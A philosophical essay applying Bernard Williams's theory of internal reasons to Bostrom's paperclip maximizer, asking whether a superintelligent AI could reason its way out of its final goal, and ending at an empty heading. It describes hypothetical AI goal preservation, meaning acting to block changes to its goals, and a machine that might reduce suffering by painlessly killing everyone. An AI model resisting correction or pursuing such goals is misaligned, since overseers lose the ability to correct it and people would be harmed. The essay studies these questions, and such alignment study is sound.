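# Williams's internal reasons and whether an AI could reason its way out of its final goal

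## Williams's test and the questions it raises about an AI

AI safety researchers and moral philosophers both ask whether an artificial intelligence could reason its way out of its own goal. The usual example is a machine that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Would such a machine stop wanting paperclips if it knew everything and reasoned perfectly?

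If a sufficiently capable AI would reason its way out of a mistaken final goal, its intelligence would itself be a safeguard against its makers' errors. Otherwise, the makers have to get the goal right beforehand. Bostrom took the latter view, and thought the choice of a superintelligence's first goal might settle the whole human future.

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead to it from motives the person already has. Williams was writing about people, but his account can also be applied to the paperclip machine by asking what moves it now and where sound reasoning could take it from there.

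### Reasons, motives and a bottle of petrol

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, while a motivating reason explains why somebody did it. When a couple is choosing a restaurant, onion rings the size of doughnuts count in favour of going and the lack of parking counts against, whatever causes them to go or stay at home. Williams's thesis concerns normative reasons.

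Williams called a reason internal if the agent has it only because sound reasoning from the agent's own motives leads to it. An external reason would hold even if no such reasoning were possible. Reasons internalism is the view that all reasons for action are internal. Moral judgement internalism is a different view, that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby moved, or has reason, to do it. That view would bear on a machine that had already concluded that making paperclips was wrong, whereas reasons internalism applies even to a machine that has reached no moral conclusions.

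Williams called the starting point of the reasoning the agent's "subjective motivational set". He used "desire" as a formal term for anything in the set, but he warned that the word could mislead, because the set also includes dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects, none of which has to be selfish. How far the set extends beyond these is disputed. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, describes a narrow reading, on which every member is at least something like a desire, and a wide one, on which the set includes any bare disposition to be moved by a thought. The difference can matter for an AI. Suppose that an AI wants only paperclips but is built so that a vivid description of suffering would make it hesitate. On the wide reading, that susceptibility is already one of its motives, whereas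 on the narrow reading it is a fact about how the AI is built and cannot be a starting point for its reasoning.

The simplest theory of internal reasons would be that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy some desire of theirs. Williams called this the sub-Humean model, because philosophers sometimes ascribe it to David Hume, whose own views were more complex. He thought it much too simple and amended it with four propositions:

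1. A statement that an agent has an internal reason is false if the agent's motivational set contains nothing suitable to support it.
2. A motive gives no reason for an action if the motive itself depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the action would serve it.
3. Agents can be mistaken about their internal reasons. They may believe in one that they lack, or fail to notice one that they have.
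4. Agents can discover their internal reasons by deliberating.

Williams illustrates the second proposition with a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain his action just as they would if it were gin, and he acts rationally relative to his false belief. Yet it would be very odd to say that he had a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thought he did. Williams considered saying that the man had a reason because his desire and belief explain the action, but he wanted to account for the agent's rationality as well as the causes of his behaviour, so he rejected this view.

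The proposition has two halves because there are two ways to describe what the man wants. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, the desire itself rests on a false belief. If he wants to drink gin, the desire is fine, but he is wrong to think this bottle will satisfy it. Once somebody tells him the truth, he no longer wants the contents of the bottle but still wants gin. Much of the argument about AI goals depends on which of these two desires an AI's goal resembles.

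The man also has a reason he has overlooked. Sophie-Grace Chappell and Nicholas Smyth explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) that he would be motivated not to drink the stuff if he realised what it was, so he has an internal reason not to drink it. Williams limited such reasons to cases where the unknown fact bears fairly closely and immediately on what the agent is doing. Where the connection is remote, we should say only that the agent would have a reason if he knew the fact.

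A harder case is a person with no interest in what he needs. When a patient persistently denies caring about his health, other people still tell him that he has reason to take his medicine. Williams thought that they often mean this in the internal sense, because they assume that at some level the patient must want to be well. If he really does not, if his indifference does not depend on a false belief, and if no deliberation could change it, then he has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams stressed that these are strong assumptions and that we seldom know them to be true of a person. For an imagined machine, however, we can stipulate that it wants nothing but paperclips, and then we have no basis for assuming that deep down it must want something else.

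In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams (1995) restated the view that an agent has a reason to do something only if the agent could reach that conclusion by a "sound deliberative route" from existing motives. He presented this as at least a necessary condition. Chappell and Smyth complain that readers widely mistake it for a full definition, though they also find signs that Williams privately believed something stronger. As a necessary condition, it implies that if no sound route leads from the paperclip machine's motives to giving up paperclips, the machine has no reason to give them up. If a route does exist, the machine meets a condition for having such a reason, but this doesn't establish that it has one. Even if it has one, other reasons might outweigh it. Williams pointed out that people have reason to do many things which they have better reasons not to do.

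### What counts as deliberation

The result of Williams's test therefore depends on what the deliberative route may include. He allowed much more than most people expect from a philosopher in Hume's tradition. The agent may remove false beliefs and reason about means, but Williams did not think that merely discovering that one thing causes another was practical reasoning. Reasoning becomes practical when the agent looks for the most convenient, economical or pleasant way to get what it wants, and the agent's other motives govern that choice. A traveller who wants to reach Edinburgh and hates flying has reason to take the train.

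An agent with several aims can also work out how to combine them, for instance by pursuing them one after another. If it cannot resolve a conflict between them, it can consider which matters most to it. Williams added that this weighing does not require measuring every aim on a common scale.

Another operation, specification, makes a vague end definite. Someone who wants an entertaining evening, for example, has to decide what would make for one. Dinner with friends would be the entertainment itself, not a means to it in the way that a taxi is a means of getting to the dinner.

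Finally, imagination can remove desires or create new ones. A man may favour some development because he has never properly pictured life after it, and he may lose the desire once he does, alone or with other people's help. *Properly Proleptic Blame* (Bagley 2017) gives the example of a person with no wish to take up bird-watching, who would find it worthwhile if she paid attention to what it involves and how it would fit with her other interests. On Williams's view, she may already have reason to take it up.

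Deliberation can therefore remove motives as well as add them, and Williams warned against treating the motivational set as fixed. Removal matters more for the paperclip question, because the hope is that the machine will lose a desire. Williams's examples show two ways this can happen. A desire that depends on a false belief, like the desire to drink what is in the bottle, disappears when the agent gives up the belief. Vivid imagination can also remove a desire, even when the agent could not have identified a particular false belief behind it. Finding a better means to an end, by contrast, leaves the end unchanged.

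Williams refused to draw a line where rational thought ends. He held that it shades by degrees into inspiration and even conversion, with "no fixed boundaries", and he regarded this vagueness as a merit of his theory because practical reasoning really is vague in this way. In *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, Patrick Fleming traces the vagueness to two sources. Deliberation follows imagination, which has no rules, and the motivational set may itself be indeterminate, so that there is no exact fact about what the agent wants. Fleming argues that the second source would remain even for someone who rejected the first. A designer might therefore replace an AI's free imagination with strict procedure and still leave it unclear what the system ultimately wants.

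Bagley points out that what an agent could conclude by sound deliberation may differ from what it would conclude. Several sound routes may start from the same motives and reach different conclusions, depending on how the agent weighs the same considerations, and its present attitudes need not determine which route it takes. So it is not enough to ask whether deliberation leads an agent away from its goal, because it may do so on every sound route, only some, or none.

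Williams did not think that agents deliberate by inspecting their own motives. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, compares motives to eyes, which a person needs in order to see but which do not appear in the field of vision. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration will think about the human beings, and would misunderstand the belief if he tried to justify it by citing his own desires. A theorist can still say, from outside, that the belief moves him because of what is in his motivational set. Similarly, the paperclip machine might consider only which plan yields more paperclips, without thinking about its own goal, and an observer could still ask what its reasoning starts from.

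### The test, step by step

The machine in the paperclip question knows everything, which is more than Williams required. He asked that deliberation be free of relevant false beliefs, and he made some allowance for facts the agent does not know. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed a stricter standard, which Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, sets out as three conditions: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Idealized deliberation, the reasoning an agent would do with full information and no mistakes, follows this stricter standard because it gives reasoning the best chance of changing the goal. But a result that depends on some remote fact may not count, on Williams's account, as a reason the agent has today.

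With that adjustment, his account becomes a procedure that one can apply to any agent, human or artificial:

1. List the motives. Write down everything that can move the agent, including loyalties, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate, and mark which things it wants for their own sake.
2. Correct the beliefs. Take away every relevant false belief, supply the missing facts, and strike out any motive that depended on an error.
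3. Run each operation. Look for better means, order the aims in time, weigh those that conflict, specify those that are vague, and imagine the outcomes vividly.
4. See whether the final goal survives. Record whether it survives on every sound route, on some of them, or on none.

The man with the petrol is a simple first case. His list includes the wishes to have a gin and tonic, to drink what is in the bottle, and presumably not to poison himself. Correcting his belief that the bottle holds gin removes the second wish, and reasoning about means then leads him to look for a different bottle. He still likes gin, because nothing he has learned about petrol counts against it.

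Chappell and Smyth's example of a bank robber shows how much depends on the first step. A real bank robber very probably wants to belong to society and to be loved and admired, and sound reasoning from those motives may well lead him to give up robbery. He would therefore probably be wrong to claim that he has no reason to refrain because he cares about nothing he would gain by it. A similar argument would show that nearly everyone has reason to behave decently. Chappell and Smyth observe that the argument's weakness is that it depends on the person having such motives. It would not apply to a robber who lacked the ordinary social motives, however well he reasoned.

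Smith disputed this dependence on the starting point. He expected all agents to end up with the same desires, whatever they started with, once they had full information and had resolved the conflicts among their desires. If so, the list at step one would make no difference to the outcome. Richard Joyce, who otherwise accepted Smith's theory of reasons, answered that agents' final desires depend on their initial ones. Human beings are poor evidence in this dispute because they share so many motives. If they agreed after long reflection, the agreement might come from the reflection or from the shared starting point. We can separate the two explanations, at least in thought, by considering an agent with an utterly foreign motive, like the paperclip machine.

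Surviving the test does not make a goal a good one. At the end of *Internal and external reasons*, Williams denied that anyone could define rational action in a way entirely independent of the agent's existing motivations. He also denied that a purely egoistic person must be irrational, and remarked that "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality". One may still call such a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. Similarly, someone who finds no fault in the paperclip machine's reasoning can still call the machine a catastrophe.

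### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. For the paperclip machine, getting steel is an instrumental goal and making paperclips is the final one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a position on one of two orthogonal axes doesn't determine the position on the other. A brilliant AI might have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom admitted a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

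"Intelligence" here means what it meant for Bostrom, which is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Stuart Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, thought "efficiency" would be a better word. Bostrom chose this narrow sense because he wanted to work out what various systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without meeting a philosopher's richer standard of rationality.

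Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), distinguish a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which nearly every pairing is possible in at least one environment. They offer counterexamples to the strong version but not to the weak one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating intelligence from goals, arguing that in living organisms knowledge and values evolved together and serve the same drive towards survival and growth. This is a fair description of organisms, but it counts for less against a claim about every possible agent, including agents that did not evolve.

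Deliberation in Williams's sense covers more than intelligence in Bostrom's. Prediction and planning include correcting beliefs and looking for better means, but they do not obviously include weighing conflicting ends, making vague ends specific, or losing a desire after imagining its object. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense and hardly deliberate about its ends. The orthogonality thesis does not settle how such a machine would do on the four-step test, and a single failure on the test would not refute the thesis. If one machine lost its goal under idealized deliberation, that would show only that this goal was unstable in a machine that deliberated in that way. Other combinations of goal and intelligence would remain possible.

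### Three questions about the same machine

People who disagree about the paperclip machine may be answering different questions: whether it has a reason to give up its goal, whether idealized deliberation would lead it to do so, and what the actual system would do if someone built it and ran it.

The answers differ for the man with the petrol. He has no reason to drink it, and idealized deliberation would stop him, but he will drink it anyway if nobody warns him. An AI could be in the same position. A sound route might lead from its motives to a different goal, but the system might never take it, because it never examines its ends or because its conclusions about them don't affect its behaviour. It might also act to prevent changes to its present goals. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and a plainer name is goal preservation.

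A system's goal can also change without any deliberation supporting the change, as when engineers retrain the system or a fault corrupts its memory. Observing whether a machine has dropped its goal is therefore not enough to establish whether it had a reason to.

The questions about reasons and deliberation are more closely related, because Williams's thesis connects them. If he was right and sound reasoning cannot lead the machine away from making paperclips, then it has no reason to stop, however terrible the results for everyone else. Someone who believes in external reasons can accept every finding of the test and still hold that the machine ought to stop, has a reason to stop, and is defective in failing to see this. Williams thought such claims were false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. He argued this using the example of Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character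 whose family wants him to become a soldier. Even if Williams was wrong about this, it does not follow that the machine will stop. He observed that the truth of an external reason statement could never by itself explain what anyone did, and predicting what the machine will do requires some account of what would motivate it.

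## Owen Wingrave: can reasoning create a wholly new motive?

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams retells Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, which Benjamin Britten later made into an opera. Owen's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen has no motive to join. He hates everything about military life, and all his desires lead in another direction.

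The Wingraves could say that there is a reason for Owen to join the army. Williams asks us to suppose that they would stand by this claim even if they learned that no sound deliberation could lead Owen from his motives to joining. They think the reason exists whatever his motives are, so their claim is about an external reason. If they meant instead that deep down he wants to join, they would be making a hopeful guess about his motives.

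Williams pointed out that a claim about external reasons, like the family's, need not be a moral one, and he left open how "there is a reason for him to" relates to "he ought to". Most readers probably side with Owen, so they are unlikely to accept the family's claim just because they like what the family wants. Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* describes a less comfortable example from Williams. A nasty husband has no motive from which sound deliberation could lead him to be nice to his wife, and Williams concluded that he has no reason to be nice to her. Many people will agree that Owen has no reason to do what his family wants but reject the same conclusion about the husband, even though Williams's argument is the same in both cases.

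### From the reason to the motive

Williams began with the claim that if there are reasons for action, people must sometimes act for those reasons, which must then appear in some correct explanation of what they did. Suppose Owen's family is right that he has a reason to join the army. He already had that reason when he had no interest in the army, so the reason alone cannot explain his joining if he one day does. Something else must connect it with his behaviour, most obviously a belief. Owen might enlist because he has come to believe that his family's tradition of military honour is a reason to.

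The belief has to be about a particular consideration. People sometimes act believing only that there is some reason to, because they trust an authority or remember that there was a reason but not what it was. Williams treated these as secondary cases.

Williams conceded to his opponents that believing something to be a reason plausibly gives a person some motive to act on it, provided that this leaves room for weakness of will. But once Owen believes that family honour is a reason to enlist, he is disposed to approve of certain things and to feel certain emotions, so he now has an internal reason. Studying someone who already holds this belief therefore cannot tell us what an external reason would be. We have to ask how Owen, who had no such motive when his family argued with him, could come to hold the belief.

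Owen could acquire a motive to join the army in many ways. His family's rhetoric might stir him into acquiring the motive and the belief that he has a reason to join together. That would not help anyone who defends external reasons, since rhetoric can also persuade people of false things. The defender needs Owen to acquire the motive because he comes to believe he has a reason to join, and to believe this because he is considering the matter correctly, which Williams took to mean deliberating correctly. The family's claim then means roughly that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to join the army, whatever motives he started with.

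Williams thought that reasoning could not give Owen a wholly new motive. Owen would have to reach it rationally from the motives he already had. If he could do so in any of the ways that Williams counted as deliberation, such as weighing aims against each other or picturing an outcome more fully, he would have had an internal reason all along. But the example assumes that Owen has no motive from which he could deliberate to the new one.

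Deliberation can still give people new motives, as Williams insisted. He denied only that it could create a motive with no rational connection to any they already had.

### An agent who wants to do whatever there is reason to do

One reply is that Owen already has a suitable motive if he is rational. On this view, a rational agent has a general disposition to do whatever he believes there is reason to do. When he concludes that there is a reason to enlist, that disposition gives him a motive to enlist, even if he has no other.

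Williams answered that this only postpones the problem. The disposition has no effect until Owen believes that there is a reason for him to enlist, and we still need to know what that belief amounts to. If he believes that rational deliberation would give him a motive to enlist, something must make that belief true, and a desire that only the belief activates cannot. Finlay compares this appeal to the disposition with Baron Munchausen lifting himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If Owen's readiness to act on the belief could justify it, he could just as well conclude that his ancestry was a reason to become a monk.

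Finlay also reports a reply from the philosopher Jay Wallace. Externalists, the philosophers who accept external reasons, meant the general disposition to explain how a belief about reasons leads to action, not to settle which considerations are reasons. They can explain what reasons are in some other way, or hold that a reason cannot be defined in simpler terms. This answers the charge of circularity but does not help the Wingraves much. It explains how Owen could act on a true claim about his reasons, but they still have to show that their claim is true.

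### Does the argument depend on Hume?

Many critics think that Williams took a disputed theory of motivation for granted. According to the Humean theory of motivation, nobody acts without a desire, and beliefs alone are never enough. On the standard reading, which Finlay sets out in order to reject it, Williams argued as follows:

1. A consideration is a reason for someone to act only if believing it could move that person to act.
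2. Believing it could move the person only if something in the person's motivational set could bring this about.
3. If the reason is external, the motivational set contains nothing that could do so.
4. Therefore there are no external reasons.

If the motivational set contains only desires and similar states, line 2 is the Humean theory. Critics object that this is a claim about causes, which nobody can know without evidence. Perhaps a belief can move someone by itself. Even if every action needs a desire, deliberating might produce a new desire that does not derive from any earlier one. For example, Owen might spend a week thinking about his grandfather's letters and end up wanting to enlist, although no earlier desire accounts for the change.

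The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that "could" is ambiguous. If it means "would, if the person were fully rational", line 1 is plausible, but an externalist can reject line 2 on the grounds that some people are irrational because they lack a certain desire. If it means "would under some conditions, given the person's actual psychology", line 2 is plausible, but line 1 assumes what Williams set out to prove.

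These objections seriously weaken the four-line argument, but they do less damage to what Williams wrote, because he allowed that a belief may move someone and that imagination can create new desires. He would have asked whether Owen was considering the matter correctly during his week with the letters. If the letters merely happened to set off a desire to enlist, as a fever might, they support the family's claim no better than rhetoric does. If they gave Owen a more vivid sense of something he was already disposed to admire, such as courage, he had an internal reason before he opened them. An externalist needs a change that is neither an accident nor a development of motives Owen already had, and it is not enough to show that a belief could cause a desire.

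### What reason requires

Christine Korsgaard raises a more fundamental objection. In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), she separated two doubts about reason's role in action. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason alone can give any guidance about what to do, while motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason can move anyone to act. Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* traces the classic form of content scepticism to Hume, who held that desires determine our ends and reason only identifies the means.

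Korsgaard argued that motivational scepticism always presupposes content scepticism. If some principle of pure reason did tell everyone how to act, a person who was unmoved by it would to that extent be irrational, and his indifference would not count against the principle. We therefore cannot infer that reason is unable to move people unless we have already decided that there is no such principle. Korsgaard thought that Williams had assumed this without arguing for it.

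Williams wrote in a later paper that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard on the matter, and he counted Kant among the philosophers who believe only in internal reasons. This agreement makes sense because Korsgaard held that if pure practical reason exists, something in us must make us capable of acting on its conclusions, and that it belongs to the motivational set. If every agent has such a faculty, then they all have an internal reason to care about whatever its proper exercise would lead them to care about. The remaining dispute is over how much the faculty can establish.

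Owen's indifference to the army is not evidence that his family is wrong, but Korsgaard's argument does not support the family either, since it shows only what would follow if there were a suitable principle. The Wingraves would have to state a principle that binds every rational agent and derive from it that the descendants of soldiers should be soldiers, and it is hard to imagine what that principle would be. More general requirements have a better chance, and Korsgaard later tried to derive morality from what it takes to be an agent. Whether that works depends on the derivation, and no general theory of motivation will settle it in advance.

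### Conversion and upbringing

John McDowell took a different line from Korsgaard in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), questioning whether a person who comes to see an external reason must get there by deliberating. Someone whose upbringing left him indifferent to other people's feelings may be unable to reason his way into caring about them. A better upbringing would have made him care, and something like a conversion might still do so. If he then sees things correctly, he sees a reason that was there all along, even though correct reasoning did not lead him to it.

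This reply shows that Williams moved quickly from considering a matter correctly to deliberating correctly. It also fits how some people change. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* starts from the observation that people can think about the same things in different ways. The paper's examples are a drawing in which one person sees a duck and another a rabbit, and a durian that looks tasty to one person while another has always been put off by its smell. A convert may come to see everything differently without learning any new facts.

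The same examples are a problem for McDowell. The drawing fits the duck and the rabbit equally well, and someone who switches from one to the other has not corrected a mistake. The Wingraves might convert Owen to military honour, while a pacifist friend converts one of his cousins away from it. Each convert would feel that he had finally seen what he used to miss. We need a standard that does not come from the conversion to decide between them.

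McDowell's standard is the ideally virtuous person, who sees situations as they are and responds well to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a common complaint that accounts of this kind are trivial. If virtue means responding to the reasons there are, then every reason would move a virtuous person by definition, and the account doesn't tell us which reasons there are.

Williams answered McDowell in 1995. He agreed that he had been wrong to single out "irrational" as the crucial word in the dispute. But he maintained that a statement about someone's reasons should be distinctively about that person, and not merely apply a general judgement about how people should be. The claim that a virtuous man would be nice to his wife is about virtue. It implies that the nasty husband falls short of virtue, which Williams was willing to say without adding that the husband has a reason to change.

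McDowell can reply that this leaves out an important fact, which is that the husband is missing something real. But he and Williams need not disagree about what will happen, since neither expects the husband to become kind by reasoning from the motives he has.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram suggested a less dramatic route to an external reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. New experiences give people new reasons for belief, and an unexpected pleasure may likewise show someone a reason for action that none of his earlier desires supported. Owen might be surprised to find that he loved the comradeship of a barracks. If the motivational set includes bare dispositions, his capacity to enjoy that life was already in it, so his reason was internal. If the set includes only desires and similar states, his reason was external, and Williams's account leaves it out.

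### How a false claim can become true

In his later work on blame, Williams explained why people go on making claims like the family's. Blame can be what he called a "proleptic mechanism", in which people treat someone as having a reason he does not yet have, and this may give him one. It works through a more general motive, such as the wish for other people's respect. If Owen wants his family to respect him, their insistence may give him a motive to enlist, and a claim that was false when they first made it may become true.

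Bagley concedes that some of these mechanisms amount to little more than intimidation or peer pressure. They also depend on a motive the listener already has, so they would not move a man who did not care what anyone thought of him. In the original paper, Williams said that once a speaker clearly gives up any appeal to the listener's motives, suggesting that the listener is irrational is "bluff".

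### What kind of claim internalism is

Finlay thinks that nearly everybody has misread Williams's original argument. On his interpretation, Williams was explaining what the words "a reason" mean, not merely claiming that a reason must be capable of moving the person who has it. To call something a reason for Owen to enlist is to say that it explains why he would have some motive to enlist if he deliberated soundly.

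Finlay connects this with Donald Davidson, who had argued in 1963 that the reasons that justify an action are also its causes. Because people can be wrong about their reasons, as the man with the petrol was, Williams tied reasons to what people would do without false beliefs or ignorance. He did not also tie them to what people would do if they were moral or prudent. He thought anyone who deliberates can be presumed to want correct facts and correct reasoning. Telling an amoral woman that she has her facts wrong puts pressure on her, but telling her that she would act rightly if she cared about morality does not.

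On this reading, the trouble with Owen's supposed reason lies in the difference between two beliefs: that his ancestors were soldiers, which he accepts, and that this fact is a reason for him to enlist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the second belief might well move him if he came to hold it. But if nothing in him would let the fact itself move him, that fact cannot explain why he would enlist after sound deliberation, so the belief is false.

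Finlay's version does not rely on the Humean theory of motivation, because it requires only dispositions, not desires. Its weak point is that it defines a reason as an explanation of why somebody would do something. Finlay himself suspects that a reason instead explains why to do it, or what would be good about doing it, and an externalist who adopts that definition escapes the argument. Finlay claims that Williams has been misunderstood, but does not try to show that Williams was right.

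Brunero reports that few of the philosophers who claim to understand Williams's argument find it convincing, and he looks for better arguments. Julia Markovits, for example, argues by analogy that what people have reason to believe depends mostly on what they already believe, so what they have reason to do depends on what they already want. Brunero replies with the case of a physician who prescribes a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. We do not blame her if she took every care and nobody could have expected the allergy, but we do if she knew about it and did not care. Ignorance can excuse her in a way that indifference cannot, so a main motive for tying reasons to existing beliefs does not carry over to desires. Brunero concludes that neither Markovits's argument nor the other recent ones he examines give sufficient grounds for internalism.

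Queloz asks what internalism is for. Many philosophers have treated it as a rule for deliberating, under which people should check their own motives before accepting that they have a reason. He argues that this conflicts with Williams's later work, which criticises people who attend to their own generosity when they should be attending to what somebody needs. Queloz therefore reads internalism as an explanation given from what Williams called "the ethnographic stance". An ethnographer can learn to think like the people around him and work out what counts as a reason for them without adopting their reasons. People can take the same stance towards themselves and see that their reasons depend on their dispositions.

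Queloz and Finlay disagree about how motives enter deliberation. In Finlay's reconstruction, they serve as evidence, because a person reasons from facts about his own motives to a conclusion about what he would do. Queloz cites Williams's last book, where Williams says that people's motives are expressed in their decisions and are not primarily evidence for them. This supports Queloz's account of Williams's final view, but it does not settle what Williams meant in 1979.

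### Who has to prove what about an AI

Anyone who says that reason alone would make the paperclip machine give up its goal, whatever it wants now, is making a claim like the Wingraves'. Williams put the burden of proof on the person who makes such a claim. Since that person thinks every rational agent would accept the requirement, he must say exactly what error in reasoning an agent makes by rejecting it. It is not enough to point out that the machine does not care about people, because everyone agrees about that and the question is whether it is an error in reasoning.

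Anyone certain that a machine could never reason its way out of its goal also needs an account of how it reasons and a full list of what can move it. Finlay cites Rachel Cohon's objection that nobody can judge whether an agent's motives limit its reasoning without a fairly definite idea of what reasoning includes, and Williams deliberately left that idea vague. His argument shows at most that a reasoned change of goal must start from something already in the machine.

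Korsgaard's reply offers the most to those who hope an AI could reason its way out of its final goal, but they would have to show that some principle of reason counts against the goal and that the AI can govern itself by such principles. Finlay notes that even Korsgaard does not think a being without the capacity to reason could have reasons. A system that was very good at prediction and planning might still lack the capacity she had in mind.

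McDowell's reply offers them much less. Retraining is probably the nearest thing to a conversion in an AI. Engineers might give the machine better goals that way, and it might then recognise reasons it had missed, but thinking would not have produced the change. As the critics of the Humean theory point out, some line of thought might also simply cause a new goal to appear. But nothing about this process favours good goals over bad ones, and it could also turn a kindly machine into one that makes paperclips.

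Designers might instead try to build a machine that wants only to do whatever it has reason to do. Such a machine would be ready to act on any conclusion about its reasons. But if Williams was right, an agent's reasons depend on its other motives, and this machine would have no other motives from which to work out its reasons.

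## A paperclip maximizer with one exact goal

The paperclip machine is easiest to test when its motivational set has only one member. Suppose it wants to maximize the number of paperclips that ever exist, and wants nothing else for its own sake. Suppose too that its designers defined a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, so there is never any doubt about what to count. Bostrom thought such a machine was easy to conceive of, and expected it to be easier to build than one with anything like human values.

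The machine ranks outcomes by the utility function U = P, where P is the number of paperclips. When it is unsure what a plan will do, it picks the plan with the highest expected P.

### Running the test

The machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It pursues steel, energy and a good understanding of human psychology only as means to that goal.

Correcting the machine's beliefs changes its plans but not its goal. The man with the petrol lost his desire for what was in the bottle because he had wanted it only under a false belief about what it was. The machine's desire for paperclips doesn't depend on any belief about them, such as that people need them. It already knows that nobody will be left to use them once it has used up the people and the paper. If it learns that its designers chose the goal as a joke, it will still want paperclips as much as before.

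A paperclip maximizer has less to consider than a person does when choosing means to an end. Williams noted that people's other motives guide their choice of means, and the maximizer has no other motives. It has no aversion to delay or tedium, so it would wait a thousand years for one extra paperclip.

An agent needs at least two aims to order them in time or resolve a conflict between them. The machine faces hard choices, such as whether to turn a tonne of steel into paperclips now or into another factory, but the expected number of paperclips settles every one of them. Stricter accounts of deliberation don't change this. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* (Lillehammer 2000) reports that the philosopher Gilbert Harman takes sound deliberation to mean making an agent's beliefs and desires as unified and coherent as possible, but a single desire has no other desires to conflict with. Deliberation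 can't make the goal more specific either, because the definition of a paperclip is already exact.

Imagination is the last way the machine might reason itself out of its goal. A person who vividly pictured a universe of paperclips would probably feel horror, or at least boredom, because she cares about company, forests and much else that such a universe would lack. The machine can picture the same universe in far more detail, but it cares about nothing besides paperclips, so it would have no reason to object.

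Lillehammer describes a man who cannot reason his way into caring about other people because he cannot imagine how his actions affect them. He would care if he could imagine it, so therapy might help him. It would not help the machine in this way, because the machine's imagination is already perfect. This assumes that imagining pain means representing it accurately and in detail. If it also means feeling some of the pain and wanting it to stop, then idealizing the machine's imagination gives it a second motive.

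Sound reasoning therefore wouldn't lead the machine to give up its goal, and if Williams was right, it has no reason to do so, except in the unusual case where giving up the goal would produce more paperclips.

### Adding a mild dislike of suffering

The machine could still want paperclips but also mildly dislike suffering, measured in days of severe pain. It would then rank outcomes by U = P − wS, where P is the number of paperclips, S is the number of days of severe pain, and w is the number of paperclips it would give up to prevent one such day. This formula is simpler than Williams's account of deliberation, because he denied that weighing two aims requires a common scale, but it clearly shows the difference between outweighing a goal and removing it.

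The machine can build a fast factory, which makes more paperclips but injures people, or a slow one that injures nobody. It can also build nothing. The last four columns give the value of U for different weights.

| Plan | Paperclips | Days of pain | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast factory | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 500,000 | −500,000 |
| Slow factory | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
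| No factory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 1 the machine dislikes suffering but still builds the fast factory. It switches to the slow one once w passes 2, because the fast factory makes 100,000 more paperclips but causes 50,000 more days of pain. If the slow factory is unavailable, the machine prefers to build nothing only once w passes 20.

Suppose that w is 30 and the fast factory is the only option. The machine makes no paperclips, but it still has its goal. An observer could test this by offering it one paperclip that causes nobody any pain. The machine would take it, because P counts for as much in its ranking as before. A machine that had lost the goal, and ranked outcomes by U = −wS alone, would be indifferent. In Williams's terms, the first machine still has a reason to build the fast factory and a stronger reason not to.

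The difference matters for safety because a machine will pursue an outweighed goal again once doing so causes little enough suffering. If somebody invents a painless way to run the fast factory, the first machine will start it. It also has a motive to look for such a method, and one way to prevent suffering is to kill everybody painlessly. Even without that option, a mild dislike of suffering would not stop the machine from hurting many people if that made enough paperclips. The Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²⁷ grams of iron. If turning it all into one-gram paperclips caused each of eight billion people a hundred days of severe pain, the machine would go ahead unless w exceeded about 2.5 quadrillion.

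Deliberation can do more for this machine than for the first one. Vividly imagining the injuries might raise w from 1 to 5, and the machine would then choose the slow factory. It would dislike suffering more, but its desire for paperclips would be unchanged. Removing that desire would require a further connection between the two motives. A man who enjoys veal might learn how some farmers raise the calves. He may stop eating veal and still miss it, or the thought of the calves may spoil the taste for him. In the second case, he must already have been disposed to stop enjoying something on learning that it involved cruelty. The machine with two motives has no such disposition unless we add one.

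Williams describes a man who stops wanting some development after imagining what it would be like. This man probably hasn't reasoned his way out of a final goal. He presumably wanted the development because he expected to enjoy the result, so his wish depended on another desire, which he still has.

### Does the machine deliberate at all?

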